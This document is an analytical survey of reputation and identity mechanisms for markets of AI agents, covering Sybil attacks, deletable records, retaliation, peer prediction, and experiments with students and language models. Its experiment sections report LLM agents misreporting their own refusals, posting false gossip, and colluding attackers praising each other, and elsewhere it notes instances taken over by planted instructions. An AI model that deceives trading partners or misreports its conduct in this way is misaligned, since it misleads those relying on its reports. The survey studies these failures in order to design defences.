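The issuer could still guess which operator is behind a name if it appears right after that operator's request, so operators should wait a random time before using a new name. Participation is voluntary, but agents treat any partner without an issued name as a cheat. They can trust newcomers who have one immediately, and the average payoff returns to nearly 1 without fees or dues.

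The guarantee depends on how well the issuer checks identities. Friedman and Resnick note that somebody could collect several names by using other people's identities. A firm could presumably do the same by setting up new companies. The issuer also has to decide how large a market each name covers. A name that covers more activities carries more history and is harder to escape, but it links activities that an operator may want to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

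### Many names at once

In whitewashing, a party replaces its name with a new one, while in a Sybil attack it uses many names at once, for example to praise itself. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats the two as separate threats. The name "Sybil" comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities, and according to *Distributed Computing Column 43*, Douceur first used it for computer networks in 2002.

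A remedy for whitewashing may do little against Sybils. A fee of 0.5 per identity removes the profit from a single lie, but creating ten fake identities to praise an agent would cost only 5, and a good reputation can be worth hundreds in the running example.

Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that no symmetric scoring rule can stop agents from improving their rank with fake names, known as Sybils. Such a rule works on a network in which each link shows how much one agent trusts another, and its scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the agents are. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, is symmetric. Intuitively, an attacker can copy the whole network using fake names, and a symmetric rule must give the copy of the best agent the same score as the original. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, adds that the result holds even if the attacker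 can create only one extra name.

Asymmetric rules start from an agent that the observer already trusts, often the observer itself. In the max-flow rule, an agent's score is the amount of trust that can reach it through the network, given the capacity of each link. Suppose honest agents' links to an attacker have a total capacity of 5. The attacker can claim unlimited trust in its Sybils, but none can score above 5 because all their trust has to pass through the attacker. Loiseau lists PathRank as another asymmetric rule that prevents Sybils from improving an agent's rank.

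This protection applies to each name separately. An attacker with 1,000 Sybils would have 1,000 names that each score 5. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that the max-flow rule therefore still allows attacks whose total gain grows without limit. If a score of 5 is enough to win a buyer's trust, the attacker can tell one lie under each name.

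Stannat and colleagues propose conditions that limit an attacker's total gain to some multiple of what it has contributed to honest agents. They also correct a 2011 result by Seuken and Parkes, which had suggested that no reasonable rule could achieve this. They acknowledge that their standard is rather loose, since an attack can still be profitable.

Asymmetric rules can also make a justified punishment look like cheating again, because observers who each start from their own contacts can give the same agent different scores. Observers who all start from the same trusted agents will agree on scores, but the whole market then depends on whoever chose those agents.

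### Copies under one name

Even a name that nobody can discard is useful only if past conduct under it predicts future conduct and the party that gains from a lie is also harmed by the bad record. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) lists determining what an agent's identity on a network should refer to as the first research challenge, because several agents may share one device and one agent may use several devices at once.

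*AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent configuration, with its instructions, tools and credentials, may run as thousands of instances at once. If the instances are alike, the record of one is a good guide to the others, and 1,000 of them can build up a lifetime's record in a single period. That record is a poor guide to an instance that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in what it reads. If one operator runs all the copies, it also bears the loss when any of them lies.

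But copying lets an operator tell many lies before the record is updated. Dues or a fee of 0.5 deter a single lie, but two copies that lie at the same time under one name gain 1 and risk only that name. Even if names are permanent and a single lie leads to permanent exclusion, an agent that normally makes one deal per period has only about 999 to lose. An operator that suddenly launched 2,000 copies and had them all lie would gain 1,000.

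A market could prevent this by limiting how many deals a name can have open at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves part of an agent's total allowance before the agent acts and issues a single-use credential, so parallel copies cannot each use the full amount. The protocol is meant to keep agents within their authority, but the same check could cap how much is at stake under one name.

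### A new model behind an old name

An operator can replace the model that runs an agent without changing the agent's name. The operator still has an incentive to keep the agent honest, because it loses if the agent lies, but the agent's old record may be a poor guide to how it will behave now. In Tang and colleagues' simulated tool market, sellers given the same instructions made several times as many unsupported claims when running on one model as on any of the other four.

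Some researchers define identity so that it survives a change of model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the agent as the authorised line of succession and treats models as resources it uses. This definition settles who may use the agent's name but not how the agent will behave. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents stay true to a declared identity across different models, but it does not follow a single agent as it switches from one model to another.

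*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers signal material changes to a model and that this trigger a new check of the agent's credentials. It would be safer to keep the agent's old record after such a change and mark which version produced each entry. If the record restarted, an operator could erase a bad one by installing an update. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes identity tokens that already have fields for an agent's model, provider and version.

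### Names for sale

When an operator sells a name with its record, the buyer's conduct may be unrelated to the seller's. Yet allowing such sales can improve incentives. An agent about to leave the market normally has nothing to lose by lying, but if it can sell its name, a last lie would lower the price. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis (2000) in which private sales, for this reason, keep agents honest until they leave.

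The buyer of a name also has a reason to stay honest. With dues of 0.5, a clean name is worth about 0.5 more than a new one, so a buyer that pays this premium and then lies gains 0.5 but destroys the value it paid for. Trade in names is therefore fairly harmless when a record works as a bond. It does more damage when partners read the record as evidence of skill or honest training. Tadelis (1999) found that sales of names by more skilled owners to less skilled ones weaken that evidence but don't eliminate it.

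The Singapore report recommends credentials that an agent cannot transfer. This restriction protects the record as evidence, but it brings back the incentive to lie before leaving and does not stop an operator from selling the whole company. Copying is easier to control. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* allows only one authorised successor to continue under a name, even if several copies have the same memories.

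### One operator behind many agents

If an operator runs 100 agents under unrelated names, a lie by one agent damages only that agent's record. The operator loses nothing if that agent's customers move to another of the operator's agents. The agents may share a model and instructions, in which case one agent's record would help predict how the others behave, but buyers cannot use it that way unless they know that the same operator runs them.

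Several proposals would link agents to their owners. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that the owner sign a credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and expires at a set time. The owner could also revoke it early. Buyers could then combine the records of all agents with the same owner. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a responsible human "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They warn that owners who risk liability will try to hide the link, for instance behind layers of subsidiaries. Requiring an owner therefore raises the price of a fresh start from nothing to roughly the cost of a new company, which deters only lies that would earn less than that.

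The link also has to hold when an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, which passes it to a third. *AI Identity* describes the lack of a deployed standard for checking such chains as the central gap in accountability. Without such a standard, an operator could have an unlinked agent lie for it.

Linking names to owners is most important for agents that exist only briefly. The OpenID paper describes three kinds of identity, and they suit a reputation system to different degrees:

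| What the name belongs to | How long a record can grow | Who loses from a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting service, with model and version attached | As long as the service runs | Its operator |
| A user's session | Until the session ends, unless the record passes to the user | The user, if it does |
| A single instance | Until the instance closes | Nobody after that, unless the name leads to an owner |

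Where operators cannot control their agents closely, Arbel and colleagues argue that the law also needs "thick" identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals. They propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would act only through a digital certificate and hold its own money and computing power. If a lie lost the A-corp business, the agents controlling those resources would suffer, so they would have reason to share the certificate only with agents they trusted. This incentive works only if the agents care about resources, and the market would still need to stop owners from replacing an A-corp with a bad reputation by starting a new one.

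Most of the technical proposals concern authentication, which is a different problem. The Singapore report describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests and how Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets websites verify such signatures. Because a signature can show that two requests came from holders of the same key, nobody can easily blame another agent for a lie it did not tell. But signatures cannot show that two keys belong to different operators. To establish that, somebody has to check operators when they register, as Friedman and Resnick's issuer does. Chinese regulators have called for a central platform where users could look up an agent's developer and certification, and a Chinese standards committee is drafting separate identifiers for an agent's software package and for each running instance. The platform could count an operator's names if it verified operators as well as agents.

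## Deleted entries and dishonest reports

An operator tied to one name may still be able to change its record. Restaurants on Yelp sometimes bribe customers to take down bad reviews, and an agent that keeps its own log could leave out deals it wants to hide. Even a log that nobody can edit can be incomplete or wrong, because the agents that report to it may prefer to stay silent or lie.

### What deletion does to incentives

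Pei studies an infinite market in which every dealing adds an entry about the agent's own conduct. Before its next dealing, the agent can delete any of its entries. The next partner sees what is left, but not how many dealings the agent has had. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Pei proves that agents with long enough careers almost always cheat:

1. An agent can delete whatever its latest dealing added and keep the record it had before. Its prospects, meaning the total payoff it can expect from then on, therefore never fall.
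2. Since a liar can keep its prospects as they are, honesty is worthwhile only if it raises them by at least as much as it costs. It costs at least the smaller of g and ℓ, which is 0.5 in the running example.
3. Prospects cannot rise forever, because even an agent that cheats an honest partner every time gets only 1 + g per dealing.
4. An agent can therefore be honest only a limited number of times. The average is at most

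(1 + g)/min(g, ℓ) × δ/(1 − δ).

In the running example this comes to about 3,000 honest acts, more than the 1,000 dealings an agent can expect. But δ combines the chance that the agent stays in the market with how much it cares about later payoffs. Both affect the limit on honest acts, but only the chance of staying affects the length of a career. If careers grow longer and agents still care a little less about each later payoff, the limit becomes a small fraction of an agent's dealings. The next table applies Pei's formula to agents that value a payoff in the next dealing at 0.999 of the same payoff now, even if they are sure to stay.

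| Expected dealings in a career | Ceiling on the share of honest acts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

If agents discount the future only because they may have to leave, the ceiling is 95% for a career of any length, which is hardly a restriction. This is nearly the case for AI agents that deal quickly.

Another of Pei's theorems is more damaging to the running example. If g ≤ ℓ and agents can delete entries, everybody always cheats, however long careers are and however accurate the entries. The theorem covers first-order records and equilibria that survive small private shocks to payoffs. An agent with the best possible prospects has nothing to gain from honesty, so it will certainly cheat. When g ≤ ℓ, partners are no more willing to be honest with an agent who is certain to cheat than with any other. The best record therefore brings no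 better treatment than any other, so no agent has a reason to earn it. Pei's 2024 draft applies the same reasoning to buyers and sellers. Buyers want to trust sellers who are likely to be honest, but the seller with the best record would certainly lie.

### Juniors and seniors

Some honesty can survive deletion if g > ℓ and careers are neither too short nor too long. In Pei's construction, juniors have no honest act on record and seniors have at least one. Seniors cheat everyone. Juniors are always honest with seniors and sometimes honest with other juniors.

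A junior accepts being cheated because a single honest act makes it a senior, and it can then exploit juniors for the rest of its career. Since g > ℓ, an agent gives up less by being honest when its partner cheats. So if a junior is indifferent between honesty and cheating when it meets another junior, it strictly prefers honesty when it meets a senior.

If records are accurate, no agent is honest more than once, so the share of honest acts falls as careers lengthen. In most repeated games, by contrast, a longer future makes honesty easier to sustain. With g = 0.5, ℓ = 0.25 and agents that discount only because they may leave, about 42% of acts are honest when agents expect two dealings, 10% when they expect ten and 0.1% when they expect 1,000. Longer careers also leave fewer juniors to exploit. If agents value a payoff in the next dealing at 99% of the same payoff now, becoming a senior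 stops being worthwhile once careers exceed roughly 500 dealings, and this equilibrium disappears.

### Invented entries

Agents may also be able to add entries, for example by writing their own reviews. If the record never errs, this does no harm, because partners can refuse to trust anyone with even one bad entry, and adding fake praise doesn't remove it.

Errors change this. An agent that could improve its prospects by adding praise would already have done so, so its prospects can only fall. Honest agents' prospects then fall too, because they occasionally receive bad entries that they cannot remove. By the same counting argument, agents with long enough careers almost always cheat. If g ≥ ℓ, everybody always cheats. Honesty therefore fails in the running example, where g and ℓ are equal, as it also does when agents can delete entries. Pei assumes that an agent can add as many entries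 as it likes at once, and leaves open whether the result for long careers holds when there is a limit.

Making deletion unreliable is not enough to keep agents honest. If each agent gets the chance to delete old entries before 99% of its dealings, Pei's proof implies that, with the running example's payoffs, at most about 4% of acts are honest in very long careers. If agents get that chance before only 90% of dealings, the ceiling is 44%. A platform could instead wipe randomly chosen records to shorten agents' effective careers, but the general ceiling of 95% would remain.

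### Logs that show gaps

Pei's argument fails at the first step if the log is append-only, meaning that nobody can alter or remove an entry, because a liar then cannot return to the record it had before the lie.

If agents do control which entries they show, a visible count of their dealings can have much the same effect. Suppose a registry lists 500 dealings for an agent, and the agent shows entries for 480. A partner can assume that the other 20 were failures, because the agent would have shown every success. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) describes how to collect such a count. Before each dealing, the partners sign and time-stamp a statement of their intent to deal, then send it to a public repository. Because they register before either knows how the deal will turn out, they cannot leave only the bad ones off the list.

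The inference is weaker when entries can be missing for innocent reasons. Suppose 70% of buyers leave a review, and a seller deletes the bad reviews, which are one in ten. After 1,000 dealings, the seller has 630 reviews when buyers would expect 700, a shortfall of nearly five standard deviations. After 20 dealings, the shortfall is between one and two reviews, which could easily be chance. A log of AI agents' dealings could avoid this problem if every registered deal had to have an entry.

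### Retaliation

A buyer that warns others puts effort into the report, gets little in return, and may face retaliation. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other and each rating appeared immediately, so a seller could answer a bad rating with one of its own. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. When neither side's rating was positive, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with a negative one within a day.

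Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating, but fear of it probably kept many more buyers from complaining. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect score. Dellarocas and Wood, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. They inferred this partly from missing ratings. According to Pei's draft, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) also found far more dissatisfied customers on eBay than negative reviews.

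In spring 2007, eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and showed sellers just the averages. Sellers retaliated 47% of the time when a buyer left a negative open rating, but only 0.4% of the time when the buyer gave the lowest detailed rating and a positive open one. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

Bolton and colleagues also compared designs in a laboratory market with 192 students. Under the old rules, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding hidden ratings by buyers raised those gains by 27%. In a double-blind design, where neither side could see the other's rating before leaving its own, gains rose by 16%, though this increase could have been due to chance. The share of buyers who left a rating fell from about 80% to 68% in this design, perhaps because sellers could no longer reward a good rating with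 one in return.

One-sided rating suits trades in which only the seller can cheat. It leaves a buyer's misconduct out of the record, including threats to leave a bad rating unless the seller pays. When both sides can cheat, both need records, so double-blind rating is the natural choice. A market for AI agents could prevent the drop in the number of ratings by requiring each agent to file a rating before it trades again. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that when both sides are tempted to cheat, the volume of trade must be restricted to make truthful reports worthwhile, but not when only one side is tempted.

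### Victims that hide the offence

A victim may have a reason to stay silent even if nobody can retaliate. In Ali and Miller's 2016 example, Ann, Bob and Carol form three pairs, and each pair meets at random times at an average rate of λ. In each meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose the same a, each gains a, while a partner who shirks as the other works gains a + a². Players can conceal past dealings but cannot invent or alter them.

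If players discount the future at rate r, the threat of losing one partner can sustain an effort of λ/r. If everyone had to reveal everything, a cheat would lose both partners, and the effort could be twice as high.

Suppose reporting is voluntary, exclusion is permanent, and Ann has cheated Bob. If Bob tells Carol when they next meet, they will both shun Ann. They will then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain effort of at most λ/r. Bob can instead say nothing and cheat Carol while she works at the higher level. He prefers to do this whenever the agreed effort is above λ/r. Voluntary reports therefore add nothing to what pairs could achieve separately. Ali and Miller prove the same for any number of players.

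Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to report honestly, because he wants to be in good standing when Ann returns, and cheating Carol would put that at risk. With n players, temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion if r < 2λ(n − 3). Ali and Miller's scheme forgives each offender at a separate random time. If it forgave everyone at once, Bob could cheat Carol and return together with Ann, and the scheme would do no better than pairs acting separately.

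The running example easily meets this condition, since r is about 0.001 and the right-hand side is about 2. But the temptation to hide an offence is much weaker there, because a victim that loses one possible partner in a million has almost as much to lose as before. The proof rules out permanent exclusion by considering a case in which everyone except an agent's current partner has cheated that agent. This would almost never happen in a large market, so permanent exclusion could still work as an approximate equilibrium, as the blacklists do. Ali and Miller's result matters more for small groups of agents that deal with one another regularly.

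A public list of meetings also makes permanent exclusion work again, because Carol can see when Bob is hiding a meeting with Ann. But exclusion also requires evidence of what happened in the meeting. If outsiders can verify only that it took place, Ann and Bob both prefer to claim that it went well. A log entry signed by both parties can therefore be false, even if one of them was the victim.

### Paying for truthful reports

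Another approach is to make a reporter's payoff independent of its verdict, as Compte did, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, for players with a public channel. In a market of a million agents, the payoff is already nearly independent, because a reporter will rarely meet the same partner again. But an indifferent reporter has no reason to check a service carefully, and a small bribe is enough to make it lie.

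*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a method called peer prediction for cases where nobody can check a report against the truth. It pays reporters according to how well their reports predict someone else's.

In one example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a good experience, a buyer should estimate a 71% chance that the next buyer will also have one. After a bad experience, the estimate should be 54%. Paying buyers for matching the next buyer's report would therefore fail, because even a disappointed buyer would expect that report to be good and would report a good experience too.

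Under peer prediction, the system works out these probabilities from the buyer's report. It then pays the logarithm of the probability it gave to what another buyer actually reports. If the other buyer is honest, the expected scores are:

| Buyer's experience | Score for reporting "good" | Score for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty gives the higher score in both rows. The scores are negative, but a fixed bonus can offset that without affecting the incentives. The points can also count towards a reporter's standing, so the method need not involve money.

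The difference after a bad experience is only 0.06. The system would have to multiply the scores by about eight to outweigh a gain of 0.5 from a false report. A buyer could then lose about 3 to 10 on a single report before the bonus, while an honest deal is worth 1.

Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria. If everyone always reports "good", each buyer scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. A buyer that reported "bad" instead would score −0.62, so no buyer gains by deviating. Always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium, though each buyer then scores only −0.77. Buyers that want to maximise their scores would therefore do best to agree to always report "good".

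The method also assumes that quality is fixed. Miller and colleagues warn that a seller could vary its quality strategically, in which case one buyer's experience may be a poor guide to the next buyer's. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to detect lies, because a dishonest seller can choose which buyers to deceive.

### Reporters that share a model

Peer prediction assumes that buyers' errors are independent given the product's quality, but AI agents that run the same model may misjudge the same service in the same way. These shared errors can strengthen the incentive to report honestly. If two copies of a model always reach the same judgment, a disappointed buyer knows that the other copy will also report "bad".

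Reports carry less information when they come from copies that make the same errors. In the example above, one bad report raises the probability that the product is of low quality from 50% to 79%. A second, independent bad report raises it to 93%, but any number of further reports from such copies would leave it at 79%.

Shared habits can also create new uninformative equilibria. Suppose 65% of sellers' messages sound confident, regardless of quality, and all copies notice which ones do. If they all report "good" for confident messages and "bad" for the rest, they always agree. Their average score is −0.49, better than the −0.63 they would get by being honest. In Advani's study of false refund claims, the judges took confident wording as a sign of finished work, which suggests that language models could end up in such an equilibrium without planning to. Copies of one model may also settle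 on uniform praise more easily than strangers do, because each can guess what the others will do.

A market could reduce these problems by comparing reports from agents that run different models, though different models may still share some errors. Checking reports against the facts is more reliable. Miller and colleagues note that the system is simpler if it has its own information, because it can reward reporters for predicting that information instead of one another's reports. Uniform praise would then no longer be profitable. The running example requires accurate audits of roughly 1.4% of dealings. At that rate, a penalty of about 36 for each false report uncovered would outweigh a gain of 0.5. An established agent whose good standing is worth nearly 1,000 has more than enough to lose. But the auditor must not share the reporters' errors, so an audit by another copy of the same model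 would add little.

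## What experiments with people and language models show

Economists have run experiments with small groups of students to test whether strangers reach the honesty that the folk theorems allow. Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with language-model agents. Experimenters usually call the honest move "cooperation".

### Strangers in the laboratory

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) had students play the prisoner's dilemma in small groups, with a randomly chosen partner in each period. Duffy and Ochs (2008) ran a similar experiment with a stronger temptation to cheat in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*. In both experiments, the game continued after each period with probability δ. The payoffs below are rescaled so that mutual honesty pays 1 and mutual dishonesty pays 0.

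| Experiment | Group size | δ | g and ℓ | What players saw | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 0.95 | 0.33 | Own dealings | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 0.95 | 0.33 | All moves, without names | 58.6% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 0.95 | 0.33 | All moves, with names | 81.5% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 0.95 | 0.33 | Own dealings | 23.6% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 0.90 | 1 | Own dealings | 7.5% |
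| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 0.90 | 1 | Own dealings and partner's last move | below 20% |
| Duffy and Ochs | fixed pairs | 0.90 | 1 | Own dealings | over 50% |

Contagion was an equilibrium in the small groups of both experiments. Duffy and Ochs calculated that, with their payoffs, it would be an equilibrium in any group of up to 30. Yet cooperation among their randomly matched students fell towards zero with experience, and it was no more common in groups of six than in groups of 14. In Camera and Casari's groups of four, however, cooperation rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two.

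Some students behaved as the contagion strategy requires. In the groups of four where players saw only their own dealings, a typical student who had met a cheat became 43 to 55 percentage points less likely to cooperate, and the effect lasted. But about 40% of choices did not fit the strategy. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, found that permanent punishment described individual play poorly and that strategies varied widely.

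Players who always cheat may help explain the failure in the larger groups, since in theory one such player is enough to defeat contagion. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each of 14 students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Between three and seven students per session said they never would, and those students then cheated about 99% of the time.

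Habit explains little of why people cooperate more with fixed partners than with random ones. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, cooperation collapsed immediately when a group switched from fixed pairs to random matching, and rose just as quickly when a group switched the other way.

Names helped a great deal in Camera and Casari's experiment, but students who could look up everyone's history mostly punished people who had cheated them personally and tended to ignore what a partner had done to others. Personal retaliation is enough in a group of four, because any two players meet in one period out of three on average, and the threat of it deters cheating at any δ above 0.5. A large market requires third parties to punish cheats.

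Camera and Casari also went beyond reputation alone by letting some students fine their partner, giving up 5 points to take 10 from them. Fines raised cooperation from 59.5% to 74.2%, but the share of possible gains that students achieved rose only from 60% to 65% because fining used up points.

Players in both experiments saw their partner's move without error. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* provides more encouraging laboratory evidence for noisy signals.

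### Language models that gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 in the donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Each run had nine agents. The recipient saw exactly what the donor did. In the runs with gossip, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to a permanent log that showed names and that everyone could read. This setup is closer to the public announcements that Compte and others studied than to blacklists.

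With these payoffs, reputation can make giving worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.2. The table shows how often agents gave. In the fourth column, the agents knew how many rounds the game would last, so giving was not an equilibrium. In the last column, δ was below 0.2. In the other columns, δ was 0.99.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
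| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini behaved much as the theory predicts for self-interested players. They gave when a good reputation was valuable and hardly ever otherwise. At δ = 0.5, above the threshold, they gave 80% and 97% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time there was gossip, whether or not giving benefited it, so its behavior is little evidence about the effect of reputation.

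The zeros in the "no gossip" column show that most of these models did not attempt contagion, but they are not evidence that contagion is impossible. Zhu and colleagues argue that cheating is the only equilibrium when agents see only their own dealings. Their proof assumes that agents respond only to public information, which rules out contagion.

The games were also very short. The prompt described an endless game, but the researchers stopped it after 36 meetings. Each agent met each of the others once and had just four chances to give. The results therefore show how the models reason about an endless game, but not how they behave over a long one.

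### Incentives or wording?

Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which both partners could give at the same time, with the same cost and benefit. The incentives to cooperate were essentially the same, but some models behaved very differently. With gossip, LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated 17% of the time, compared with 94% in the other game. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time, compared with 36% in the other game. The games differed in group size and in whether partners moved together, but differences this large suggest that the description of the game strongly affects how these models behave.

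The prompts also helped the agents considerably. Zhu and colleagues instructed each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and warned it that public messages might affect how others treated it later. In the main runs, they added advice on how to check whether a single deviation would pay. When they removed that advice from the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2's cooperation fell from 70% to 14%, while DeepSeek Reasoner's stayed at 100%. Operators may therefore have to tell weaker models to protect their reputations.

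A market with six sellers and six buyers was closer to ordinary trade. Sellers chose high or low quality, and buyers chose an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one or nothing. When a buyer chose the customised product, the seller earned 2 by supplying high quality and 3 by supplying low quality.

| Model | High quality, no reviews | High quality, with reviews | Customised purchases, with reviews |
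|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 11% | 99% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 26% | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 13% | 0% |

GPT-4o Mini was very generous in the donation game, but as a seller it mostly sold low-quality goods, even when buyers posted reviews. Its generosity therefore seems to depend on the setting and would be a poor basis for trust in a market. Kimi-K2's sellers, by contrast, were almost always honest, but its buyers were slow to trust them, so honest sellers earned less than they would have with more trusting buyers.

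Earlier studies leave the same question open. According to Zhu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation could evolve among language-model agents in donation games with a fixed end, but only from favourable starting conditions. Cooperation is not an equilibrium in such games, so the kind of self-interest assumed in the theory cannot explain it. Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents explicit reputation scores, but included some altruistic agents from the start. Perrault and Wilder's results for newer models were also mixed.

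### False reports

Zhu and colleagues let agents lie in their messages, and some messages were false. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent that had received nothing praised the donor for cooperating. A Qwen3 agent that had received a donation accused the donor of cheating and advised others to shun it. Neither agent had an obvious reason to lie, so such messages may be closer to noise than to strategy.

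In one set of runs, donors could also report on themselves. DeepSeek Reasoner always gave and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini nearly always did both. LLaMA 4 Maverick gave 15% of the time and reported truthfully 15% of the time, which suggests it misreported almost every refusal. Qwen3 agents never gave. One reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so others might not know whether to believe the donor or the recipient.

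These lies did not help the Qwen3 agents, which all ended up with nothing. But every agent in a group ran on the same model, so the liars had no honest agents to exploit. A single liar in an honest group might have done better.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always cheated, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because the ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience. This is encouraging, since we can conclude little about malicious gossip from the theory. However, the attackers were easy to catch because they cheated in every dealing. An agent that dealt honestly and lied only about its competitors would be harder to expose, and in a large market few agents would have experience of their own to check its reports against.

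The form of the messages mattered less than whether the agents knew what they meant. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had explained what these meant, o4-mini's giving fell from 98% to 20%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick's from 94% to 10%. Once all agents knew that 1 meant approval, four of the eight models gave at least 99% of the time. The other four gave less often than with written gossip, but with only five runs per model, none of those gaps is much larger than its standard error. A one-bit label may therefore work about as well as written gossip if all agents read it the same way.

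### Models as judges of reputation

Unlike a simple label, written gossip can explain why an agent withheld help. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium proof does not use such explanations. Donors refuse to give to anyone reported as a cheat, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that punishes a cheat therefore gets a bad report itself, so it would rather give. Their result still holds with a harsher strategy, in which everyone stops giving after any reported refusal. In practice, the agent best placed to explain a justified refusal is the cheat that was refused, and it has a strong incentive to leave the explanation out.

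Readers would also have to accept the excuse. Wei and colleagues tested whether language models would accept it, using their game in which three agents contribute to a common pool. They gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of one act and the reputations of all three agents, and asked whether the act was acceptable. Each model judged each case 50 times.

Given only the basic facts, both models approved of almost every contribution and disapproved of almost every refusal, regardless of who the partners were. This is image scoring, a rule that counts even justified punishment as an offence. Wei and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. In one, they summarised what the "leading eight" norms have in common. In the other, they asked for judgments that would sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and added that refusing to help can be acceptable as punishment.

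Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of refusals when the other two agents were bad. But the models still approved in only a minority of judgments when a good agent refused because exactly one partner was bad, which is the case that matters most for stability. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to judge reputations reliably. The models were also too harsh in condemning agents that carried out a necessary punishment.

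The wording may have contributed to this result. The researchers called the two acts X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome". A judge could easily find that praiseworthy whatever the consequences. Replacing X and Y with "cooperate" and "defect" made little difference, but the description stayed the same. The models also had nothing at stake, so the experiment does not show how they would treat a bad partner in a game they were playing themselves.

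A registry could avoid the problem by using a model only to determine what each agent did. A fixed rule could then assign the new label based on that action and the partner's standing, so the model's views on punishment would no longer matter.

### Lying and losing business

None of these games fully captures an agent that misdescribes a service and later loses customers for it. Sellers in Zhu and colleagues' market could supply low quality but did not write descriptions, while those in *Toolflation* wrote descriptions but had no reputation to lose.

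The two designs would be fairly simple to combine. The tool market could show buyers each seller's name and past results, with a random tenth of the successes marked as failures. Because the researchers know what each tool returns, they could tell whether sellers were becoming more honest or just choosing claims that buyers found hard to check. Running the same market with several sets of instructions would help separate the effect of incentives from the effect of the instructions' wording.

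### Experiments still missing

**Large populations.** The largest groups described above had 14 people or 12 language-model agents. Whether partners can discipline each other without outside help depends on (1 − δ)N, which is 0.2 for Camera and Casari's groups of four, 1.4 for Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14, and 1,000 in the running example. Contagion depends on (1 − δ) log₂ N, which is 0.38 for Duffy and Ochs's larger groups and 0.02 in the running example. By that measure, contagion should be easier in a market of a million patient agents than it was among 14 students, although the market would also contain far more errors and permanent cheats.

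Public gossip would need a different design at that scale. Agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments read the entire log before each decision. The researchers suggest storing the log elsewhere and retrieving only the messages about the current partner. But with their limit of 150 words per message, 1,000 reports about one agent could still total 150,000 words.

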